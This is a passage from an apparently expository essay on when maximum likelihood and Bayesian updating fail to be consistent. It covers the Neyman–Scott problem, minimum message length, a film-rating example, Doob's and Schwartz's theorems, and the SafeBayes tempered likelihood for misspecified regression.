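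Neyman and Scott's distinction explains Le Cam's counterexample. In an identically distributed sample, every observation gives information about the same unknown distribution, however complicated that distribution is. The important quantity is the number of observations per unknown, and for the scale that number stays at two.

Spanos is right that the standard consistency theorems do not cover this case, and recasting the model is good advice when it is possible. But "ill-defined" is too strong, because each combination of a variance and a list of weights gives every possible set of readings a definite probability density. The data also determine σ² in the limit, since Spanos's own estimate from the differences is consistent in the original model, although the maximum likelihood estimate is not.

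If maximum likelihood applies only to models with enough observations for each unknown, its users need to check this condition before they trust the result, and many will not. Neyman and Scott remarked that people faced with a new problem tend to apply the method almost automatically. Spanos also quotes the historian of statistics Stephen Stigler, who wrote in 2007 that the example "still serves as a warning" for modern models with many parameters. The film example is harder to reconcile with Spanos's position because it has no shared unknown to cancel, so there is no obvious way to recast the model while keeping the same set of possible processes.

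### Minimum message length and a Bayesian reply

Advocates of minimum message length, a Bayesian method associated with Christopher Wallace, have long used the Neyman–Scott problem to showcase the method. The learner imagines sending a coded message that states an estimate and then gives the data in a code suited to that estimate, and chooses the estimate that makes the whole message shortest on average. Stating many parameters precisely lengthens the message, so the method seems well suited to preventing overfitting. The strict version is almost always too hard to compute, so people use approximations. Brand (2016), in *MML is not Consistent for Neyman-Scott*, quotes a claim from this literature that the strict method "must be both consistent and efficient".

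The result depends on the prior. Wallace's prior is flat over the true values and proportional to 1/σ. With this prior, two of the approximations multiply the maximum likelihood estimate by J/(J − 1), which gives a consistent estimate, equal to 4 for the five objects. When Brand wrote, it was not known whether the strict method is also consistent with this prior. Brand also considers a prior proportional to 1/σ^(N+1), where N is the number of objects. With that prior, the strict method and both approximations return the maximum likelihood estimate, which is 2 for the five objects and converges to half the true variance as N grows.

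A defender could say that this only shows the prior to be a bad one. Brand replies that it is the only prior that treats the whole problem alike at every scale of measurement. He adds that the prior cannot be to blame, because the same inconsistency can arise under Wallace's prior if the problem is restated with the true values divided by σ as the parameters. The second prior is still not sensible for weighing objects, since it links the spread of their weights to the precision of the scale. But the inconsistency refutes the general claim, because consistency here came from a favourable prior and not from the principle of short messages.

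*RKL* (Brand, 2017), by the same author, proposes another Bayesian estimator and claims that it is consistent for the Neyman–Scott problem under any valid prior. For each possible estimate, the learner computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from every candidate process, treating the estimate as the truth and the candidate as the rival. She then chooses the estimate with the lowest average divergence over the posterior. The more usual order, with the candidate as the truth, overestimates the variance. Under Wallace's prior and with two readings per object, it converges to 1.5 times the true variance, because a larger estimated variance reduces the divergence caused by unavoidable errors in the weights. In Brand's version, the estimate of σ² is 1 divided by the posterior mean of 1/σ². Under Wallace's prior, that gives exactly 4 for the five objects.

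But the proof for all priors has a gap. Brand reasons that the posterior must concentrate on the true variance because some consistent estimator exists. That does not follow, and the conclusion is false for the prior that Brand had used against minimum message length. Under that prior, the posterior mean of 1/σ² is 1/2 for the five objects, so the new estimator also returns 2. The prior contains an extra factor of 1/σ for every object, so its bias toward small variances grows as fast as the evidence. With unlimited data, the posterior concentrates on half the true variance.

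## When Bayesian updating converges on the wrong answer

Maximum likelihood picks the rival that fits the data best, while a Bayesian averages over all the rivals, weighted by her prior. This averaging should protect her from the overfitting in the film example, but whether it does depends on the prior. Cheng claimed in the 2022 paper that Bayesian updating fails there too, with the posterior probability of the truth going to zero.

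### A new prior for every sample size

Cheng puts a uniform prior on 2ᴺ + 1 candidates, which are the true process and the 2ᴺ possible patterns of 3/5s and 1s for N viewers. The posterior probabilities are therefore proportional to the likelihoods. The best rival's likelihood eventually exceeds the truth's by any given factor, so Cheng concludes that the posterior probability of the truth goes to zero.

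The exact odds can be calculated because the sum of all the rivals' likelihoods is a product with one factor per viewer. A viewer who liked the film contributes 3/5 + 1 = 1.6, and one who disliked it contributes 2/5 + 0 = 0.4. The truth's factors are 1/3 and 2/3, so each like multiplies the odds against the truth by 4.8 and each dislike multiplies them by 0.6. If one viewer in three likes the film, every three viewers multiply the odds by 4.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.728, which is 1.2³, so after N viewers the odds against the truth are 1.2ᴺ to 1. With 30 viewers and 10 likes, they are 237 to 1. The best rival accounts for 2.2 of the 237, and the rest comes from the 1,023 other patterns that give the record a positive probability.

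The arithmetic is correct, but no single prior behaves like this. The probability that a learner gives to "every viewer likes the film with probability 1/3" before seeing any data cannot depend on how many viewers she will later observe. Under Cheng's rule, it is 1/3 with one viewer, 1/5 with two, and about one in a billion with 30. If she had updated on 30 responses and then met viewer 31, she would have to discard her posterior and start again from a prior with twice the odds against the truth. Each additional viewer doubles those odds, and typical responses then multiply them by 0.6 per viewer, for a net factor of 1.2. A single prior that gave the truth a probability of at most 1/(2ᴺ + 1) for every N would have to give it zero, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero.

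Cheng concedes that the prior probability of the truth vanishes, but replies that this is no problem for someone who decides by the maxmin rule before seeing the data. Such a person would first treat 1/3 as possible without assigning it a probability, and then, after seeing the data, adopt a prior that gives it a probability of one in a billion. That prior would lead them to reject the truth, even though the 30 responses favour it over the average rival by 4.5 million to 1.

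Statisticians sometimes let a prior depend on the sample size. The general theorems in Ghosal and van der Vaart's *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions for Noniid Observations* (2007) allow this. They even let the prior probability near the truth shrink as the sample grows, provided it shrinks more slowly than exponentially. In the film example, the posterior converges on the truth even if the prior odds against it grow exponentially, as long as the factor is less than 5/3 per viewer, but Cheng's prior exceeds that limit by doubling the odds with each viewer.

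### One prior for the film example

Now suppose the learner fixes her prior once. She gives probability 1/2 to the truth and 1/2 to the rivals. Under the rivals, each viewer's like probability is independently 3/5 or 1, with equal chance.

The rival half then gives each viewer an average like probability of 0.8, and it assigns every record the same probability as if every viewer's like probability were exactly 0.8. A like multiplies the odds against the truth by 0.8 ÷ 1/3 = 2.4, and a dislike multiplies them by 0.2 ÷ 2/3 = 0.3. Three typical viewers give one like and two dislikes, which multiply the odds by 2.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.216, or 0.6³, so the odds against the truth shrink as 0.6ᴺ.

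| Viewers (one third like the film) | New uniform prior: prior odds against the truth | New uniform prior: posterior odds against the truth | Fixed prior: posterior odds in favour of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 | 4.6 to 1 |
| 30 | 10⁹ to 1 | 237 to 1 | 4.5 million to 1 |
| 300 | 2 × 10⁹⁰ to 1 | 6 × 10²³ to 1 | 4 × 10⁶⁶ to 1 |

After 300 viewers, the best rival pattern still has 2,200 times the truth's likelihood. But the learner had to divide the half of her prior that she gave to rivals evenly among 2³⁰⁰ patterns before she saw the responses, so that pattern started with a probability of 2⁻³⁰¹.

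The result does not depend on the coin flips. Choi and Ramamoorthi (2008), in *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions*, extend a theorem of Stephen Walker's to independent observations with different distributions, which covers the film example. The theorem uses the affinity between two distributions, which is the sum of √(pq) over all outcomes, where p and q are the probabilities the two distributions give an outcome. It is 1 if the distributions are the same and lower otherwise. However the learner divides her prior among the rivals, the probability they together give to the next viewer liking the film is a weighted average of 3/5 and 1, so it is at least 3/5. Its affinity with the true probability of 1/3 is therefore at most 0.964. Each viewer multiplies the expected square root of the odds against the truth by at most this number. If the truth starts with probability 1/2, the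 chance that the rivals together are more probable than the truth after 300 viewers is below 1 in 60,000.

### A fixed prior that fails

Cheng's second example does use a single prior. The process belongs to one of two classes: in the lower class each viewer's like probability is 0.4 or 0.5, and in the higher class it is 0.6 or 1, with any pattern across viewers allowed. The prior is again uniform over patterns for each sample size, but here the priors for different sample sizes are consistent with each other, because they all follow from one fair coin flip that chooses the class and another for each viewer that chooses between that class's two values. The true process is in the higher class, with a like probability of 0.6 for every viewer.

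Averaged over the coin flips, the lower class gives every record the same probability as a common coin with probability 0.45, and the higher class the same as a common coin with probability 0.8. A like multiplies the odds in favour of the lower class by 0.45/0.8 = 0.5625, and a dislike multiplies them by 0.55/0.2 = 2.75. With 60 likes among 100 viewers, the odds are about 380 to 1 in favour of the lower class, which is the wrong one. The learner's prediction for the next viewer has moved from 0.625 to 0.451, further from the correct value of 0.6.

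Updating favors the lower class whenever fewer than about 63.7 percent of viewers like the film. With 100 viewers, the true process produces a rate above that threshold about 24 percent of the time. With 1,000 viewers, it does so less than 1 percent of the time, and in the long run the learner becomes certain of the wrong class.

Maximum likelihood does better here. The best pattern in the higher class gives probability 1 to each liker and 0.6 to everyone else, and with 60 likes in 100 its likelihood is about 10¹¹ times that of the best pattern in the lower class. This pattern is wrong about the 60 likers, but the processes that maximum likelihood keeps allow each later viewer either 0.6 or 1, so 0.6 for all of them remains possible. In the film example, maximum likelihood rejected the truth and Bayesian updating with a sensible prior kept it, so neither method is safer in general.

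### Berk's theorem

Cheng explains the failure with a theorem that Robert Berk proved in 1966, which Shalizi (2009) summarises in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*. If the data are independent and identically distributed and none of the candidates is true, then under some fairly strong restrictions the posterior concentrates on the candidates with the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. When the true probability is 0.6, the divergence is 0.045 for a coin with probability 0.45 and 0.105 for one with probability 0.8. The difference of 0.0594 per viewer adds up to 5.94 over 100 viewers, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of e^5.94, or about 380, in favour of the 0.45 coin.

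A theorem about misspecified sets applies here even though the possible set contains the truth. Each viewer responds only once, and the learner's prior makes the viewers' probabilities independent of each other, so the two possible values for a viewer affect the likelihood of a class only through their average. She therefore updates as if there were only two hypotheses, a common probability of 0.45 and a common probability of 0.8, and neither equals 0.6.

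The same happens with many other processes in the higher class. If a few viewers have probability 1 and the rest 0.6, the average marginal stays below 63.7 percent as long as fewer than about 9 percent of viewers have probability 1, and the learner settles on the lower class. In a long sequence, the coin flips would almost never produce such a process, since about half the viewers in the higher class should have probability 1.

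Shalizi extends Berk's theorem to data that may be neither independent nor identically distributed. The main assumption is that, for each hypothesis, the truth's average log-likelihood advantage per observation converges to a limit. Under further conditions linking the prior to the data, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest limit. The posterior of any other hypothesis shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference between its limit and the lowest one. For the higher class, that difference is the 0.0594 above.

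If the marginals vary without any regularity, their average need not converge, and then neither does the posterior. Suppose the probability of a like in the two-class example alternates between 0.6 and 1 in blocks, each 20 times as long as the one before. At the end of a long block of 0.6s, about 95 percent of all viewers have had probability 0.6, and the average marginal is about 0.62. At the end of the next block it is about 0.98. The learner swings between near certainty in the lower class and near certainty in the higher one forever, although the process was in the higher class throughout.

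### What independent guesses leave unlearned

Even if the learner finds the right class, she never learns the next viewer's probability if her prior has a separate coin flip for each viewer. Suppose she uses the fixed prior from the film example, but the truth is now 3/5 for everyone. With 60 likes among 100 viewers, the odds are about 79 to 1 in favour of the rivals, which are now the correct class. Her predicted probability that the next viewer will like the film approaches 0.8 and stays there even after a million viewers, 60 percent of whom liked it.

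She learns that anyone who disliked the film had probability 3/5 of liking it, and that anyone who liked it had a 5/8 posterior probability of having been certain to like it. But her prior treats the viewers' probabilities as unrelated, so she learns nothing about the next viewer from the first million. The posterior probability of the process with 3/5 for everyone goes to zero, since each like multiplies its share of the rival half by 3/8.

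She can avoid this by letting what she learns from some viewers change her predictions for others. Suppose that in the two-class example she puts a uniform prior between 0 and 1 on the proportion of viewers with the higher value in each class, instead of assuming it is half. The viewers then behave like flips of one coin, whose unknown probability is between 0.6 and 1 in the higher class and between 0.4 and 0.5 in the lower class. With 60 likes among 100 viewers, the odds are about 5 to 1 for the right class, and the predicted probability that the next viewer gives a like is about 0.61. With 180 likes among 300, the odds are more than 400 to 1.

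This prior is exchangeable within each class, so the posterior depends only on the number of likes. Since the average probability of a like is at most 0.5 in the lower class and at least 0.6 in the higher one, the number of likes is enough to distinguish the classes, whatever the order of the viewers. But the learner recovers only the average probability. If odd-numbered viewers like the item with probability 0.6 and even-numbered viewers with probability 1, she will predict about 0.8 for each viewer. A prior that allowed for alternating patterns would do better on this process but would not help with a less regular one.

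### A grain of truth

Both successful priors, the fixed one for the film example and the one with an unknown proportion, gave a fair amount of weight to the truth or something close to it. In work on Bayesian learning, a prior contains a "grain of truth" if it gives the true process a positive probability, a condition associated with a 1993 paper by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. Cheng uses the term for a weaker assumption, that the true process is one of those considered possible, even if its prior probability is zero. The two-class example meets Cheng's condition but not the Bayesian one, because the true process, 0.6 for everyone, is one pattern among infinitely many and the coin flips give it probability zero.

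Giving the truth a positive prior probability strongly protects a learner against rejecting it. When the truth generates the data, the expected likelihood ratio of a rival to the truth is at most 1, whether the rival is a single fixed hypothesis or a weighted average of several. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of the odds against the truth ever reaching K times their starting value is at most 1/K, even with unlimited observations. If the learner starts with probability 1/2 on the truth, the chance that its posterior probability ever falls to 1 percent is at most 1 in 99, and the chance that it converges to zero is 0.

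The grain can be small, but a smaller grain requires more data. If the learner in the two-class example moves one thousandth of her prior to 0.6 for everyone, the odds are about 5 to 1 against this process relative to the lower class after 100 viewers with 60 likes. They are about 17 to 1 in its favour after 200 viewers with 120 likes, and about 1,600 to 1 after 300 viewers with 180 likes. But the guarantee depends on which process gets the grain. A thousandth on 0.6 for everyone does not extend it to a process in which every twentieth viewer has probability 1.

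A learner who gives the truth positive prior probability may still never become certain of it. Suppose the true probability is 1/3 for every viewer, and the prior puts half its weight on this truth and half on rivals that assign each viewer either 0 or 2/3 by a separate fair coin flip. The rivals' average is also 1/3, so both halves of the prior give every possible record the same probability. The learner's probability for the truth therefore stays at 1/2 forever.

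In ordinary problems the prior usually has no grain of truth, because it spreads its weight over a continuum. Laplace's uniform prior gives probability zero to exactly 1/3 and still leads to it. A theorem that Lorraine Schwartz proved in the 1960s, which Choi and Ramamoorthi present in a modern form, explains why, for independent and identically distributed data. It has two conditions:

- For every positive number ε, the prior gives positive probability to the candidates whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth is below ε.
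- The wrong candidates in question can be told apart from the truth by a test whose error probabilities shrink exponentially as the data accumulate.

If both hold, the posterior probability of those wrong candidates goes to zero exponentially fast.

The two-class example has a good test but lacks prior probability near the truth. If the learner decides for the higher class whenever more than 55 percent of viewers like the film, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an error in either direction to e to the power −0.005N, which is below 1 percent for 1,000 viewers. But any pattern with a 1 gives some viewer no chance of disliking the film, although the truth allows it, so the pattern's divergence from the truth is infinite. Every pattern in the lower class has a divergence of at least 0.020 per viewer. Only the truth itself is closer, and its prior probability is zero. Replacing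 1 by 0.99 would not help, because the nearby patterns would be those with very few 0.99s, and the coin flips rule these out in the long run.

The February 2026 version no longer makes the claim about Bayesian updating. The 2022 abstract gave both maximum likelihood and Bayesian updating as examples of common methods that cannot guarantee better decisions, while the new abstract gives only maximum likelihood. In the body, Cheng drops the uniform prior and the two-class example, and Bayesian updating appears mainly as prior-by-prior updating. The narrower claim is right for the film example. But the two-class example was sound, and it shows that a learner can apply Bayes' rule correctly, with unlimited data and the truth among the possibilities she considers, and still become certain of something false.

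### Doob's theorem and its exceptions

A much older result seems to rule out such failures almost entirely. Joseph Doob showed that, for independent and identically distributed data and under mild technical conditions, the posterior from any prior is consistent at every candidate outside a set to which that prior gives probability zero. A Bayesian can therefore be certain, before she sees any data, that she will converge on the truth.

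These theorems allow exceptions that have prior probability zero, and Shalizi points out that the true process usually has prior probability zero too, so it may be among the exceptions. The learner in the two-class example is certain at the start that the like rate will settle at either 0.45 or 0.8. If it does, she will find the right class. But the true process produces a rate of 0.6, to which she has given probability zero. This is no reason for concern to someone who thinks that her prior describes the world accurately, but someone who chose the coin flips because she had no idea how the viewers vary has good reason to worry. Philosophers dispute how much comfort she may take from such theorems.

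Bayesian updating can also fail with identically distributed data when the candidates are complicated enough. David Freedman gave an example with whole-number observations in which the posterior is inconsistent, and he and Persi Diaconis later showed that quite natural priors can fail. They recommended studying natural priors and finding out for which candidates each one works, because a search for a prior that works for all of them was unlikely to succeed.

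Doob's theorem also shows why a grain of truth is so effective. The candidates for which the posterior is inconsistent have total prior probability zero, so a candidate with positive prior probability cannot be among them. Choi and Ramamoorthi use this to repair a prior that fails for some truth. They give half the weight to that truth and half to the old prior, and the new posterior converges on the truth. But it cannot converge exponentially fast, because an earlier theorem by Andrew Barron would then imply that the old prior had also worked. This surprised them, because they had believed that with identically distributed data consistency always comes at an exponential rate.

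### When observations differ

Doob's theorem does not carry over automatically to observations with different distributions. Choi and Ramamoorthi show that, for it to hold in this setting, unlimited data must reveal which candidate produced them. More precisely, almost every candidate under the prior must have a set of infinite data sequences that has probability one under that candidate, and the sets for different candidates must not overlap.

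The rivals in the film example fail this test. Two patterns that differ only in the first viewer's probability, 3/5 in one and 1 in the other, both allow any record in which that viewer liked the film, and no later data can distinguish them. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, Cheng correctly observes that Choi and Ramamoorthi's necessary and sufficient condition does not hold in the film example. But the condition concerns almost all candidates together, and it fails because the data cannot tell the rivals apart. With the fixed prior, the posterior still succeeds when the truth is 1/3 for everyone.

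Observations can also fail to identify a single shared number. In one of Choi and Ramamoorthi's examples, each observation is an unknown slope β times a known input, plus a normal error with variance 1, and the squared inputs have a finite sum. Suppose an experimenter starts with a dose of 1 and halves it each time, so that later observations provide almost no information about β. The squared doses add up to 4/3, which is all the information she will ever get. If her prior for β is normal with variance 1, the posterior variance falls towards 3/7 instead of 0, so she never learns β, whatever its value.

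The posterior can be consistent if the inputs do not shrink to zero. Choi and Ramamoorthi consider a straight line with unknown intercept, slope and error distribution. The error distribution is symmetric around zero, and its density is continuous and positive at zero. They assume that infinitely many inputs lie above some positive number and infinitely many lie below its negative. Then, for every prior, the posterior is consistent at all values of the three unknowns except a set with prior probability zero. The observations have different distributions, but subtracting the line leaves errors that share one, and every observation carries information about the same three unknowns.

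Ghosal and van der Vaart give conditions under which the posterior converges at a particular speed, without assuming that the observations share a distribution. For independent observations, they measure how far a candidate is from the truth by averaging the squared Hellinger distance over the observations seen so far. The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities. Like Schwartz, they require the prior to give enough weight to candidates near the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, but they average this divergence over the observations. They also limit the size of the set of candidates, measured by the number of small balls needed to cover it.

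Their examples include regressions with yes-or-no outcomes, such as when the probability of liking a film is an unknown smooth function of the viewer's age. Viewers of different ages have different marginals, but each response helps to locate the same curve, and the set of smooth curves is small enough to meet the size condition. If each viewer's probability can instead be either 3/5 or 1, regardless of the others', the number of clearly different patterns grows exponentially with the sample size, and the condition fails. The posterior can still converge on the truth, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the film example with the fixed prior shows.

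*Convergence rates of posterior distributions for observations without the iid structure* (Xing, 2008) relaxes Ghosal and van der Vaart's conditions on tests and on the size of the parameter set. Those conditions do not depend on the prior, although the set's complexity can affect the posterior only through the prior. Xing's versions weight the parts of the set by their prior probability, so a large region with very little weight does less harm.

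All these results for independent data average the distance over the observations that the learner has already seen. Two processes that agree on the first 300 viewers are at distance zero after 300 viewers, even if one has a probability of 0.6 for everyone afterwards and the other has 1. This matters little for the age curve, because a curve that is nearly right for past viewers is also nearly right for future viewers of similar ages, but it matters a great deal when viewers' probabilities are unrelated. Suppose that the truth is 0.6 for the first 29,700 viewers and 1 for the next 300, and that a candidate has 0.6 for all 30,000. The candidate's average squared distance from the truth is about 0.0045, close enough to count as nearly correct, but if the last 300 viewers are the best guide to the next one, the candidate has the wrong probability for the next viewer.

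## Fitting one common distribution to data that have none

The flexible alternatives in the film example gave every viewer a separate probability. A learner can also make the opposite mistake and assume that all observations share one distribution when they do not. Her set of candidates is then misspecified, and she can at best find the one closest to the truth.

### The closest candidate

Suppose odd-numbered viewers like a film with probability 0.2 and even-numbered viewers with probability 0.8, and the learner fits a common probability q to all of them. The likelihood is highest when q equals the fraction of viewers who liked the film, so her estimate approaches the average marginal probability, 0.5.

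A similar result holds for other kinds of outcome. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the marginals and a common distribution q equals the average divergence between the marginals and their own mean, plus the divergence between that mean and q. Only the second part depends on q, so likelihood favours the candidate closest to the average marginal. In the example, the first part is 0.193 per viewer for any common probability. If the only candidates were 0.3 and 0.6, the second part would be 0.087 for 0.3 and 0.020 for 0.6, and the learner would settle on 0.6.

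The estimate of 0.5 matches the average probability but no individual viewer's, since each viewer's is either 0.2 or 0.8. With 1,000 viewers, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.53. As an interval for the average, it is wider than necessary, because it assumes that one response has a variance of 0.25, as it would if every viewer had probability 0.5, when the variance is actually 0.16. The interval therefore covers the average about 98.6 percent of the time. The interval is misleading when the learner uses it to predict the response of a particular viewer or of a group with a different mix.

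### Blocks of doubling length

The average marginal may also have no limit, as with the doubling blocks that alternated between 0.2 and 1.0. Suppose the blocks alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 instead, again starting with one viewer at 0.2. At the end of a long block, about two thirds of all viewers so far have that block's probability. The average marginal is therefore about 0.6 after a long block of 0.8s and about 0.4 after a long block of 0.2s.

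The table gives the learner's results if the observed rate equals the average marginal.

| Blocks completed | Viewers so far | Estimate | Usual 95% interval | True probability in the next block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6 | 0.570 to 0.630 | 0.2 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 0.4 | 0.379 to 0.421 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 0.6 | 0.599 to 0.601 | 0.2 |
| 21 | 2,097,151 | 0.4 | 0.3993 to 0.4007 | 0.8 |

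The interval keeps narrowing while the estimate keeps moving by 0.2. After 20 blocks, the next estimate will differ from the current one by more than 200 times the interval's margin of error. At the end of each block, the estimate is on the wrong side of one half for the next block.

Like the learner in the two-class example, a Bayesian who considers only the common probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 swings between them. After 20 blocks, the data favour 0.6 by roughly 10³⁷⁰⁰⁰ to 1, and after 21 blocks they favour 0.4 by roughly 10⁷⁴⁰⁰⁰ to 1.

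She could easily find evidence against her assumption. Among the first 2,047 viewers, about 60 percent of the first 1,023 like the film, but only about 20 percent of the other 1,024 do. If all viewers had the same probability of liking it, this gap would be about 18 standard errors. But the likelihood of a common probability depends only on the total number of likes, so comparing common probabilities with each other will never reveal the problem.

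### Equal noise in the model, unequal noise in the data

Differences between the observations' distributions can also mislead a learner about something all the observations share, such as a regression line. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) simulated data for which the model included the correct line and was wrong only about the noise.

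Each observation had a response and 50 possible explanatory variables. The response was 0.1 times the sum of the first four variables, plus normal noise. The learner considered models with no variables, with the first one, with the first two, and so on up to all 50. Every model assumed the noise had the same variance for each observation. She gave the simple models a reasonable share of her prior.

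In the control experiment, the assumption was correct and the noise variance was 1/40 throughout. In the other experiment, a fair coin was flipped for each observation. On heads, all variables and the response were zero. On tails, the observation followed the same line as before, with a noise variance of 1/20, so the average noise variance was still 1/40. The pairs of variables and response were independent and identically distributed, but given the variables, some responses had noise and others had none.

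In both experiments, the best candidate was the four-variable model with the correct coefficients and a variance of 1/40. It had the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth and gave the best predictions by squared error. In the control experiment, Bayesian updating found it easily. With the unequal noise, the posterior moved to models with more and more variables as the data grew, and its predictions were overconfident. In a longer first version of the paper under the same title, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) reported that the squared error, averaged over the sample sizes so far, was about three times that of the best model until the sample reached 100. These results were averages over 30 runs.

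The posterior recovered in much larger samples, but took longer when the learner had 100 variables to choose from. In the control experiment the extra variables did no harm. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with infinitely many variables the posterior would never recover. They call this inconsistency, though they have not proved it for regression. Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved it for a more artificial classification problem.

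The noiseless points caused the problem, although they lie exactly on the true line. In a simpler version of the experiment, the true line was zero everywhere and the learner fitted polynomials to 100 points, about 50 of them noiseless. Standard Bayesian updating overfitted badly, but it performed very well when it used only the noisy points.

All the variables are zero at the noiseless points, so every model with an intercept near zero predicts them almost perfectly, and the likelihood of those points rises as the assumed noise variance falls. The noisy points would normally prevent a small variance, but a sample of 100 has only about 50 of them, and a model with 50 variables has enough coefficients to pass close to them all. The learner can therefore get a much higher likelihood by fitting the noise.

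This is consistent with a theorem of Andrew Barron's, though it seems to contradict it. For independent and identically distributed data, if the prior gives enough weight to the neighbourhood of the best candidate, the Bayesian's predictive distribution does almost as well on average in log-likelihood as that candidate, even if every candidate is wrong. But the predictive distribution is a mixture of the candidates, and a mixture can predict well even if its members predict badly. Here the complicated models agree at the noiseless points and disagree elsewhere, so their mixture has a small variance at zero and a larger one away from it. No single candidate can do this, since each has one variance for all points.

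In one run, after about 90 observations, the mixture's log-likelihood exceeded the best candidate's by so much that the learner's own prior and model gave a lead that large a probability below e⁻³⁰, or about one in 10 trillion. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a higher likelihood corresponds to a shorter code for the data. The learner could have taken it as a warning that her assumptions were wrong.

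How much this matters in practice depends on how often real data resemble the simulated data. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose a difficult experiment on purpose. The effect is smaller but persists if the easy points also have a little noise. They found severe problems with all of the several common alternatives they tried for choosing a model, including two standard information criteria and various forms of cross-validation. Standard Bayesian updating worked well in a few variations of the experiment, such as when the variance was fixed well above 1/40.

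### Raising the likelihood to a power

Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior. With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the learner ignores the data. For coin flips, η = 1/2 gives 100 heads in 300 flips the same effect as 50 heads in 150 would have under Bayes' rule.

A coin example from the 2014 version helps explain why this works. Suppose the true probability of heads is 0.6 and the only candidates are 0.2 and 0.8, of which 0.8 is the better. Heads multiplies the likelihood ratio of 0.2 to 0.8 by 1/4, and tails multiplies it by 4, so its expected value after one flip is 0.6 × 1/4 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.75. If 0.8 were the truth, the expected ratio would be 1, which protects a true hypothesis among the candidates but not the best of several false ones.

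With a learning rate η, the factors become (1/4)^η and 4^η. Their expected value is at most 1 for every η up to about 0.29, which restores the protection. In general, if η is small enough for the given truth and candidates, the tempered posterior equals an ordinary posterior in a modified model where the best candidate is exactly true, so the standard consistency theorems apply.

With two candidates, the learning rate changes the learner's confidence, but it doesn't change which candidate is ahead if she starts with equal odds. It matters more when there are thousands of bad candidates, because each may have only a small chance of fitting the data better than the best one, but together they can hold most of the posterior probability.

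The right value of η depends on the unknown truth, so the learner has to estimate it. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method tries values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order, predicts each observation from the earlier ones, and adds up the losses. In one version, it scores the candidates separately and averages their losses, weighted by the posterior. The method avoids scoring the mixture's prediction, which could look good through hypercompression. Choosing η by the probability of the data, the usual Bayesian criterion, fails because it rewards the mixture.

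In the main experiments, SafeBayes was slightly worse than standard updating when the noise was equal and far better when it was not. With unequal noise it needed about twice as many observations as with equal noise, as expected when half of them carry almost no information. When the learner had to use all 50 variables, SafeBayes beat standard updating even with equal noise, because the prior implied much larger coefficients than the true ones.

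A smaller η slows convergence by a factor of about 1/η, so a learner with η = 0.4 may need two and a half times as much data. Grünwald and van Ommen note in their supplementary material that the chosen rate depends on the order of the observations, even if the order means nothing. The proof that SafeBayes finds a suitable rate assumes identically distributed data and bounded likelihood ratios, and it applies to an average of all the posteriors so far. Grünwald and van Ommen also say that no learning rate can make up for a prior that puts too little weight near the best candidate.

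Evidence from real data is encouraging but limited. Rianne de Heide found that standard Bayesian regression overfitted daily maximum temperatures at Seattle's airport and air pollution data from London, and that SafeBayes did substantially better. Quadrianto and Ghahramani reported good results for a similar method. Neither method helps with the doubling blocks, where there is no best candidate. With η = 0.1, the learner's odds after 20 blocks would still be about 10³⁷⁰⁰ to 1 in favor of 0.6, and they would reverse one block later.

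### When a wrong model still settles

Later theorems relax the restrictions of Berk's theorem on identically distributed data, though Grünwald and van Ommen show that their regression example violates even one of the weakest sets of conditions. Even in simple cases, the learner settles on one answer only if the closest candidate is unique. If the coin in the last example were fair, 0.2 and 0.8 would be equally wrong. After 10,000 flips, there would still be nearly a one-in-three chance that the data were more than 10⁶⁰ times as probable under one as under the other.

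For independent observations with different distributions, Sriram and Ramamoorthi (2014), in *Posterior consistency in misspecified models for i.n.i.d response*, prove that the posterior can settle on a curve. The distribution of each response depends on known covariates, such as a person's age, and the learner's candidates are curves that assign a parameter to each covariate value. Besides some continuity and compactness assumptions, the theorem has two main conditions:

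- One candidate curve is closest to the truth, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, at every covariate value at once, and the prior gives weight to its neighbourhood.
- Every region of covariate values keeps receiving a positive share of the observations.

Quantile estimation is one example. To estimate how median income changes with age, a learner can assume that incomes have a Laplace distribution around the median, with the same spread at every age. Real incomes do not have this shape, but the closest Laplace distribution at each age is the one centred on the true median. If the candidate median curves include the true one, and incomes near the median are common enough at each age, the posterior concentrates around the true curve.

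The regression with unequal noise fails the first condition if the variance is unknown, because the best-fitting variance is zero at the noiseless points and 1/20 at the others. If the variance is fixed, the regression meets the condition, because only the line has to be learned and the true line is the best choice at every point.

The result for the doubling blocks also changes if the learner can see each viewer's kind. Suppose one kind has probability 0.2 and the other 0.8, and her candidates give each kind its own value. The share of each kind keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, so it has no limit but stays well above zero. This satisfies the second condition, so she learns both values. Shalizi's theorem does not cover this case because the averages it relies on do not converge. Both theorems give sufficient conditions, and neither applies to a learner who cannot see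 the kinds.

### Slower updating and the best mixture

A learner who mainly wants good predictions might prefer the best mixture of her candidates to the best single one. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, prove that a simple departure from Bayes' rule finds that mixture. After each observation, the learner moves only part of the way from her old belief to the Bayesian posterior, so her new belief is 1 − γ times the old belief plus γ times the posterior. The weight γ shrinks as observations accumulate, but slowly enough that its sum over all observations is infinite, as when γ = 1/n for the nth observation.

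Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 2/3 and the only candidate probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4. A Bayesian becomes certain of 3/4, the closer candidate. The slower learner's belief in 3/4 converges to 5/6, so her predicted probability of heads converges to 5/6 × 3/4 + 1/6 × 1/4 = 2/3, the true value.

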